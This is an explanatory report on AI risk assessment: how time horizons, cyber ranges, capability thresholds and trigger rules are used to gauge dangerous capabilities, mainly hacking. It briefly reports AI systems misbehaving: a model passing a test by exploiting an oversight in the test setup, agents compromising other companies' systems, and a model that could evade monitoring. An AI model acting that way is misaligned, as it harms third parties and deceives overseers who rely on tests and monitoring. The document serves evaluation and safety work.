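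A general score is least useful for predicting what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models chose to use dangerous abilities, and compared the results with the models' ratings on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. The correlation between rating and safe behaviour was about 0.10. By the formula at the start of this section, knowing a model's rating would reduce the typical prediction error from 10 points to 9.95.

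An assessor who has hazard results for earlier models can estimate how much a particular test adds:

1. Collect general scores and hazard scores for the same models, tested under the same conditions.
2. Adjust both scores for release date and, where it is known, for size or training computing.
3. Leave out one model at a time and predict its hazard score from its general score and the other models' results.
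4. Compare the typical error with the distance to the capability threshold.

If the general score usually predicts the hazard test score to within five points, and a new model is predicted to score 30 points below the threshold, the general score may be enough for a first look. If the model is predicted to score only four points below, the assessor needs the hazard test. This approach works only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. If the developer removed hazardous knowledge during training or added a great deal of biology data, the earlier relationship between the two scores would no longer hold.

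### Clean tests and messy work

A general score can also mislead because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because testers choose tasks that are easy to run and score, and developers can train their models on the same kind of task. METR's own tasks also leave out most of the earlier conversations, practical know-how and familiarity with a project that people rely on in real work. METR does not know how far performance on real work lags behind benchmark performance, or whether the gap is a constant factor or is growing. If it is growing, benchmark scores will become less informative every year.

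A longer horizon doesn't necessarily save people a proportionate amount of time. METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. For example, if a person used to step in ten times for 12 minutes each and now steps in five times for 20 minutes each, the total falls by only a sixth, from 120 minutes to 100. To measure the effect on productivity, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest of the work themselves.

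The best controlled evidence on the gap between a general score and a specific danger comes from a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Beginners in the trial had trouble choosing the right materials and noticing bad advice, and a score for software tasks would not have revealed either difficulty.

Messy real-world conditions protect against some harms more than others, so the same gap between test and reality could matter much less for one danger than for another. Someone who can try many targets and abandon the difficult ones may need only a few that resemble a clean test, but someone growing a virus has to deal with whatever goes wrong in the laboratory.

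### General ability or particular skills

Researchers disagree about why one score captures so much. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

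In the deep world, better programming and reasoning would also make a model better at planning an attack, even if its developer had avoided training it on the subject. In the contingent world, a model would get better at this only if its developer trained the relevant skills, perhaps for a harmless purpose such as drug research.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether the deep view or the contingent view were true. The early history of language models supports the deep view, because training on ordinary web text made one model good at many tasks that had needed specialised systems. The close link between hazardous knowledge and general ability in 2024 also fits it. Other evidence points towards the contingent view. Claude models that were excellent at agentic coding were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, and developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would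 make little sense if general improvement were enough. Epoch considers its own evidence for the contingent view weak.

One way to test the two views would be to check whether scores on a private benchmark for an unusual skill follow general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training. Private hazard tests may be among the better candidates, particularly for skills that developers have little commercial reason to teach.

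The evidence so far supports using general ability as a rough guide to what broadly trained models know. It gives much weaker support for predicting practical skill at one dangerous task, where a single missing ability can make a model fail, and almost none for predicting how models behave.

Specialised systems are the clearest case for the particular-skills view. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own field. A biological design model that cannot hold a conversation might not get a value at all, because it could not take four of the benchmarks. Smaller general models can have isolated strengths too. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the stronger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

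General ability still matters for these systems because they need an operator. A later agent that can run the kind of biology design program that ChatGPT agent failed to run in SecureBio's test would make the program useful to people who could not operate it themselves, even if the program had not changed. Assessors who test the agent and the program separately could miss this, so they need to test the two together.

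## Measuring cyberattack capability on the task-length scale

Testers can measure a single dangerous capability on the same scale as general autonomy. They collect tasks that require that capability, time experts on them, and fit the AI model's success rate against task length, as METR does for software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for cyberattacks. Like METR's, its result is a length of time, but it comes only from hacking tasks, so an assessor doesn't have to guess how well a software score carries over to hacking.

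### How AISI builds its cyber time horizon

In AISI's task suite, a model has to find and exploit security weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks are similar to those in the suite. The 16-minute figure depends on the human times, the required success rate and the token limit.

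AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If people really needed half as long for every task, Sonnet 4.5's horizon would be eight minutes, though the growth rate would not change. Difficulty is hard to predict in this field. The security company Irregular sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. (It solved none in the top category, "Elite".)

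The 80% success rate gives a much shorter horizon than METR's usual 50%. If success fell with task length as in the earlier worked example (β = 0.83), 16 minutes at 80% would correspond to about 85 minutes at 50%. Comparing AISI's 80% figure with METR's 50% figure therefore underestimates how good models are at hacking relative to other software work. The better rate for an assessment depends on the attacker, who needs reliability if they get only one try before the defenders notice, but not if they can easily retry.

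AISI's 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold both lower the score. In its longer simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would still improve with more. Most attackers could afford more than 2.5 million tokens, since AISI puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the low limit, the best models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

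The token limit can also make measured growth look too slow or too fast. Recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit hides some of their improvement. But a model that solves the same tasks with fewer tokens gets a longer horizon under the limit, even if it could solve no new tasks with unlimited tokens. An assessor should therefore treat AISI's horizon as a measure of what a model can do with limited tokens, and as an underestimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

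### A growth rate that kept changing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate.

The February estimate did not depend on any single model, because leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates were similar. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

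Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both of AISI's trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about half a year after releasing Sonnet 4.5. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, half a year of growth would give 27 minutes at the November rate and 39 minutes at the February rate. Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 always passed five of the six, and passed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

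AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the old trend or part of a new, faster one. This caution was justified, because the results showed that both models were above the old trend but not how far above. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so a model that passes everything might have an 80% horizon of 15 hours or 150. Six long tasks are also a small sample, and AISI had few human times for them.

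Later evidence makes an isolated break less likely. AISI raised its cyber capability forecasts throughout 2026, but models still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. However, AISI would need longer tasks to calculate a new doubling time.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. AISI had previously adapted public hacking puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

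Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, after the earlier version had failed it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

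Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two Mythos versions precisely. If both had the same 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about 26% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved.

A linked attack tests whether a model can recover from mistakes, remember what it found earlier and choose its next step. A single problem that the model can't get past stops everything after it, whereas failing one of several separate tasks doesn't affect the others. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 95% of steps would finish only 19% of attacks. Raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks it finished, from 30% to 60%.

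Under the same assumptions, a model that finished three attacks in ten would average about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so it probably tended to get stuck later in the attack. The average number of steps is a useful early warning because it can show a model getting closer to a full takeover while its completion rate is still zero.

Testing a model on separate tasks can make it look more reliable than it is. Mythos Preview passed every task of eight to 12 hours with 2.5 million tokens, but even its later version, with up to 100 million tokens, failed four of ten attempts at the 20-hour attack.

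The Last Ones was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network. The model's success is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

### A harder range without a planted route

AISI then spent five months building a range with stronger defences, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It didn't plant a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera a la prueba de ciberataque más difícil*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five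 hours* recounts, but two did:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is a much stronger result than the one on The Last Ones, but the range still lacked important defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were also off. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. AISI ran the tests without an internet connection, a sensible precaution after agents in a different cyber test had compromised another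 company's systems earlier in the year.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks on their own. Whether a simulation is easier to break into than real networks therefore depends on which networks the threat model covers.

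### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, without mentioning task length. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

There are also two ways to reach Critical. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

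GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistent operations. It chose a test for each of these skills. A model that passed all three tests might still be unable to run a real campaign, but OpenAI would no longer rule out High.

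GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. On the web application flaws test, which measures consistency, it scored 90% to its predecessor's 87%, a difference of about three runs in 102. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, so this small improvement may have mattered a lot. The gain was much larger on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed eight. GPT-5.3-Codex initially passed one of its three failed scenarios by exploiting an oversight in OpenAI's test setup, but it failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the oversight.

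OpenAI's 80% (12 of 15 scenarios) reflects a much easier standard than the 80% in AISI's horizon, because OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). Irregular's results support OpenAI's more cautious wording. The model did well on many single tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture".

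In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

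Irregular's separate test of Astra shows a large improvement but fits less well with the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of the 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench. However, it solved no Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two assessments may differ partly because their targets did. When Astra broke into a browser in Irregular's test, the browser's sandbox (a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer) was off, whereas in OpenAI's assessment Astra got through the sandbox.

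OpenAI's published evidence for attacks on "many" hardened systems is thin, since it describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. The rating was still reasonable, because underrating such a model could leave it without the protections it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only OpenAI's own staff use it. The Zero Energy result later gave some support to the other route to Critical, because the models built their own tools and devised their own methods when AISI gave them a goal and no hints.

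### What task length can and cannot tell an assessor

OpenAI justified both ratings without citing a time horizon. A horizon is more useful for planning. If the longest tasks in a test suite are eight times as long as the best model's horizon, and that horizon doubles every 4.7 months, testers have about 14 months to build harder tasks. The events of 2026 suggest starting well before then. Governments can plan in a similar way. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best models. He expected them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

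Assessors can also use the shared scale to compare hacking with general software work. AI seems to have been improving at similar rates in the two before Mythos Preview, with doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months. An assessor with only the software trend could therefore have roughly forecast progress in hacking, but would have missed the jump that followed.

But the length of a task is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. An attack that takes an expert ten minutes but works on thousands of computers can cause far more damage than a 20-hour attack on one small company. The same skills can also help defenders. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, describes how AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

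A change in cost can make a model more or less dangerous even if the length of task it can complete stays the same. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but at the median costs, the same budget would buy an attacker about two and a half times as many successful runs with the newer model. To estimate harm, an assessor has to combine the horizon with the cost of each success, the number of targets, the chance of detection and the damage each successful attack would do.

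### Whether biology could use the same scale

Some biological work done on a computer would suit the task-length scale. Designing a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, could take a specialist weeks without AI. It has several distinct steps and produces a text file that testers could check. Models released up to October 2025 could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases, but AISI found that they struggled to complete a design.

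Laboratory work fits the task-length scale badly. Much of the time goes into waiting for cells to grow, so a long procedure isn't necessarily a hard one. A model that only gives advice also can't complete the work itself, so any success rate measures the model and its user together. Knowledge questions also fit the scale badly, because an expert may know an answer at once or not at all.

Testers could instead give procedures of different lengths to two groups of beginners, one with AI and one without, and compare the length at which half of each group succeeds. This would measure uplift in units of time, but it would be very expensive, because plotting success rate against length would need many more tasks than the five in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

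For now, it makes more sense to measure the computer-based steps with a horizon and the laboratory work with uplift trials. A single biology horizon covering both could rise quickly because models improved at design, even if beginners still failed in the laboratory.

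## Using general autonomy to decide which tests are required

Some dangers, including most of those in laboratory biology, do not fit on the task-length scale. An assessor can still require specific tests once a model's general autonomy score reaches a set level. The main advantage is that this saves labor, since the laboratory trial with beginners took about 22,600 hours of people's time and no developer could repeat that for every model it releases.

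### The trigger in METR's 2024 protocol

METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could run it in about a month for a few million dollars, which is cheap only compared with training a leading model. Because the result would be so uncertain, METR suggested setting a very low threshold for concern. If a model crossed it, the developer should often pause its plans and build better-targeted tests. The developer could delay expensive safeguards until those tests showed that the risk was real.

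A model could stay under the level of concern by luck, so METR tied its rule to the confidence interval. If the 95% interval still includes the level of concern after one run of each task, the tester either repeats all the tasks until the interval lies below it or treats the model as having crossed. (The tester also has to correct for stopping early, since someone who keeps checking will eventually hit a lucky moment.)

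The scheme's weak point is that the developer may write the follow-up tests after seeing the worrying result. METR warned that companies would be under intense pressure to design tests that their models pass. Anthropic's early experience shows a less serious version of this problem. Its first safety policy counted the autonomy trigger as reached if a model passed at least half of a set of tasks, but Anthropic later tested its models on different tasks. In a discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post on the policy's 2024 revision, Anthropic defended the new tasks as a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change.

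METR's answer was to have independent experts examine any new tests, in public where possible. Before running the general autonomy test, a developer can also specify the follow-up tests and which results would count against the model.

### Where company policies put autonomy

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, treated autonomy as a separate risk domain. As McDermid and colleagues describe it, the domain covered models that could expand their capacity by acquiring resources and running more copies of themselves. The company's tests were meant to give researchers enough warning to develop protections. A high autonomy result led to protections against autonomous models, not to tests for biology or hacking. Google DeepMind dropped autonomy as a separate domain when it revised the framework in February 2025.

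OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split an older category, "model autonomy", into parts. AI self-improvement became one of three dangers that the company tracks closely, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Replication and "long-range autonomy" became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature for full tracking. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

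Long-range autonomy can still affect what OpenAI has to do. If a model has it and also reaches High or Critical in a tracked danger, OpenAI proposes in its framework to require a report on the safeguards against the model itself causing the harm. OpenAI reasonably argues that a model that could both hack and work unaided for a long time might get around the monitoring that the company relies on for every other risk.

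The framework does use automated tests to decide whether more demanding ones are needed, but separately for each danger. Every covered model takes the automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold has been reached. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", such as expert probing or a laboratory study. The scores are not strict triggers, because the group can ask for a deep dive but is not required to at any score.

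OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, a plan that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced a rule that depends on general ability. For models "of Sol capability or higher", the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. This rule works much like a trigger, but it requires a safeguard instead of a test. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

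Anthropic's October 2024 policy used autonomy as a checkpoint. According to the definition quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of advanced software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw such tasks as possible precursors to replication or automated AI research. The checkpoint served mainly as an early warning of those dangers, while the thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research required specific safeguards.

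Models soon passed the checkpoint, judging by Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's definition of the checkpoint did not use METR's tasks or success rate. But a warning level that every new leading model exceeds is no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

Anthropic's separate rule about when to test came closest to a general trigger. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the company tested for cyber, weapons and autonomy risks once a model had used four times as much computation as the last model tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, because later training could make it stronger. The October 2024 policy lengthened the interval to six months. Versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026 allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards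 if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but the passage does not quantify that distance.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reorganised the policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and Risk Reports that outside reviewers may examine. Version 3.4, from July, kept this structure. Its test of whether a model could replace the company's own researchers seems to be the closest successor to the old checkpoint. Published reports leave more to judgment than a fixed checkpoint does, so it matters who reviews them. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers.

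Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, rejected this approach. It argued in its 2025 framework that research linking such advanced abilities to real harm was still methodologically immature, and focused on the risks in its customers' actual uses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, and Anthropic came first with only 34%. The scores are based on companies' written commitments, so they do not show whether Cohere is right about autonomy.

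Cohere has a point about the research, since OpenAI also considered the threat models immature. But that is a better reason to use a trigger that takes little effort to run than to skip testing altogether. The case for waiting has also weakened since the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents caused harm that nobody had asked for.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union uses an even more general trigger than autonomy. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. It can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets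 the Code's criteria.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. OpenAI adopted the same four headings in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and a Californian law. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation.

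The Code lists autonomy among the capabilities that companies have to consider when they work out how a risk could arise, not as one of the four risks. The list also includes long-horizon planning, using tools, learning new tasks, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. A company therefore still has to assess biological risk when its model has a low autonomy score. If the score is high, the company should change how it does the assessment, for example by adding a scenario in which an agent orders materials and runs design software without help.

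The Code also requires companies to run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they define themselves. They can base these points on time, training compute or wider user access, among other things. If the results or later incidents are concerning, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly.

Companies face somewhat lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed (the reference model). This comparison is made separately for each risk. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk is unacceptable. It must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on every relevant light benchmark, apart from a negligible margin.

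A company that meets these conditions for a risk must still assess that risk itself, but it does not need independent outside evaluators. If it meets them for every risk, it can also skip the updated report that the Code otherwise requires at least every six months for its most capable models.

Requiring a comparison on every relevant benchmark is sensible, because an overall average would hide an isolated strength such as Claude Haiku 5.5's skill with RNA sequences. Under a rule like the Code's, Anthropic would have to explain why that strength does not matter before using Mythos 5.1 as the reference for biological risk.

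### A trigger based on predicting text

OpenAI has proposed a different general measure for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model crossed any of the agreed levels. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, the company wants to base these levels on perplexity and other evaluations.

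Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester looks at the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes little work because it doesn't require timing humans or scoring long tasks.

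Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well but one uses tokens twice as long, that model will have a perplexity of 16 when the other has a perplexity of 4. Companies could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same text, but they would still have to prevent anyone from training on it.

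Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a more serious problem for a safety trigger, because a developer could make a model far better at long tasks while its perplexity barely changed. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. A time horizon takes longer to measure but reflects what an agent can do much more closely. Perplexity would be more useful as an early warning within one company during training than as a common standard on its own.

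### How far below the threshold to set the trigger

If a model is just below a capability threshold, its successor may cross it before the next assessment. Stelling and colleagues therefore want thresholds to include a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The Code of Practice also requires a margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

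For a time horizon, the basic calculation is simple:

trigger = threshold / 2^(m/d)

Here m is the number of months that the margin has to cover, and d is the doubling time in months. With six months between assessments, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, and by 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 if it doubles every four. If the danger in a threat model begins at a horizon of 40 hours, the trigger has to be at about 22 hours for the slower growth rate and 14 hours for the faster one.

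| Months to cover | Growth, 7-month doubling | Trigger | Growth, 4-month doubling | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30 hours | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 8 | 2.2 times | 18 hours | 4 times | 10 hours |

The eight-month row is often the right one for a developer that assesses its models every six months, because models keep improving while the specific tests run. Participants in the laboratory trial worked for about eight weeks, not counting the time to design the trial and recruit them. If the developer pauses its work as METR suggested, it can leave out the extra months for testing.

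The margin also has to allow for measurement error, so METR's rule compares the trigger with the upper end of the confidence interval, not the central estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end in January 2026 was 12 hours 9 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, the model would have set off the 10-hour trigger, which allows for two months of follow-up testing, but not the 14-hour trigger, which leaves that time out.

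Developers can avoid a very low trigger by assessing models more often. Halving the interval reduces the growth factor to its square root, from 2.8 to 1.7 in the example. But the formula assumes steady growth, and hacking ability jumped in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's trends. Developers should therefore also test whenever a model has used much more computing than the last one, as Anthropic did.

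These growth rates describe a series of new models. A finished model becomes more capable only if someone trains it further or gives it better prompts, tools or scaffolds. If its developer has published the weights, anyone can do this, and the developer cannot take the model back after the next assessment. A six-month margin doesn't cover that case, so a developer that plans to publish weights should run the specific tests first, even if the general score is below the trigger.

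### When the alarm goes off too often

A low trigger catches dangerous models early, but it also catches many harmless ones. This is already a serious problem for leading developers. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, above the example's 10-hour trigger, so that model and every stronger successor would meet the trigger. The trigger would still be useful for smaller models and for companies that are catching up.

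The remedy is to add a quicker, risk-specific test between the general score and the large trial. Suppose eight models reach the general score that triggers further testing in a year. Giving each one a laboratory trial as large as the one with beginners would take about 181,000 hours of participants' time. If troubleshooting and protocol-writing tests cleared five of the models, trials for the other three would take about 68,000 hours. This is close to OpenAI's process of automated tests followed by deep dives, with the general score determining which models are tested.

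This only works if the middle test rarely clears a dangerous model. Knowledge questions would be a poor choice for leading models, which now outscore experts on them, so nearly all would go on to the full trial. The tester should also keep records of cleared models, so that it can use a later incident or a better test to check whether the threshold was set correctly.

A developer can save more effort by reusing earlier results, as the EU Code allows. If a new model is no better than an assessed one at anything relevant to a risk, another full test adds little. The developer should also choose follow-up tests that fit the threat model. A rise in autonomy is a strong reason to repeat a test in which an agent attacks a network alone, but a weaker reason to repeat a trial in which the model only advises the person doing the work.

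### Systems that never set it off

The opposite failure, skipping a test that was needed, is more dangerous because nobody notices it. If biology tests are required only for models that reach a certain level of general autonomy, they may never be run on a specialised biological design model, or on a chatbot that gives excellent laboratory advice but works badly alone.

A trigger based on training compute has the same gap. Developers often train specialised biology models with far less than 10^25 operations, and such models may not count as general-purpose. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by letting the European Commission designate general-purpose models below that level as posing systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that a model should be designated.

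The best remedy is a second trigger that doesn't depend on general ability. A developer could require biology tests for any model it trains on large amounts of genetic or protein data or markets to laboratories, and hacking tests for any model it trains to find software flaws. It should also give every model a short set of specific questions, whatever its autonomy score. Automated questions cost so little to run that there is no good reason to reserve them for certain models.

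Random checks would show how often these rules fail. Suppose a developer gives the full tests to a random one in ten of the models that no trigger has caught. If five of those models over several years are dangerous, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. This is a poor way to catch any particular dangerous model, since each has a 90% chance of not being selected, but finding even one would show the developer that its triggers miss some dangerous models.

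None of this helps with a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of harms. A large rise in a model's general score is a useful signal here, because a model that has become much better at many kinds of work is the most likely to have gained an ability that nobody listed. After such a rise, the developer should have experts from several fields probe the model without a fixed set of questions, and develop a new threat model from anything alarming they find.

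## Using a general score to rule dangers out

When a model scores below the trigger, its developer can put off the expensive tests. Some assessors go further and conclude from a low score that the model is very unlikely to cause a particular harm, because it lacks an ability the harm requires. Similarly, we don't need a test at sea to know that someone who can't swim ten lengths of a pool can't swim the English Channel.

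This rule-out argument has five premises:

1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The general score is a good guide to that ability.
3. The harm requires a score of at least some known level.
4. The model's true score is well below that level, so the test did not badly underestimate it.
5. The model and its successors will stay below the level until the next assessment.

With a time horizon, the last three premises amount to one inequality:

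h × e × 2^(m/d) < R

Here h is the measured horizon, e is how many times too low the measurement might be, m is the number of months to cover, d is the doubling time in months, and R is the horizon the harm requires. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of three hours that might be half the true value, and horizons double every four months. Over six months, the left side comes to 3 × 2 × 2.8, or about 17 hours. The argument works if the harm requires a horizon of 40 hours, but not if it requires 15.

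### METR's one-hour bound

METR's 2024 protocol included a simple rule-out. If a tester followed the protocol and measured a horizon below one hour, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was unlikely to exceed 0.1%. This covered the risk from storing the model's weights, using the model inside the company, releasing it, and training a successor with up to four times as much compute.

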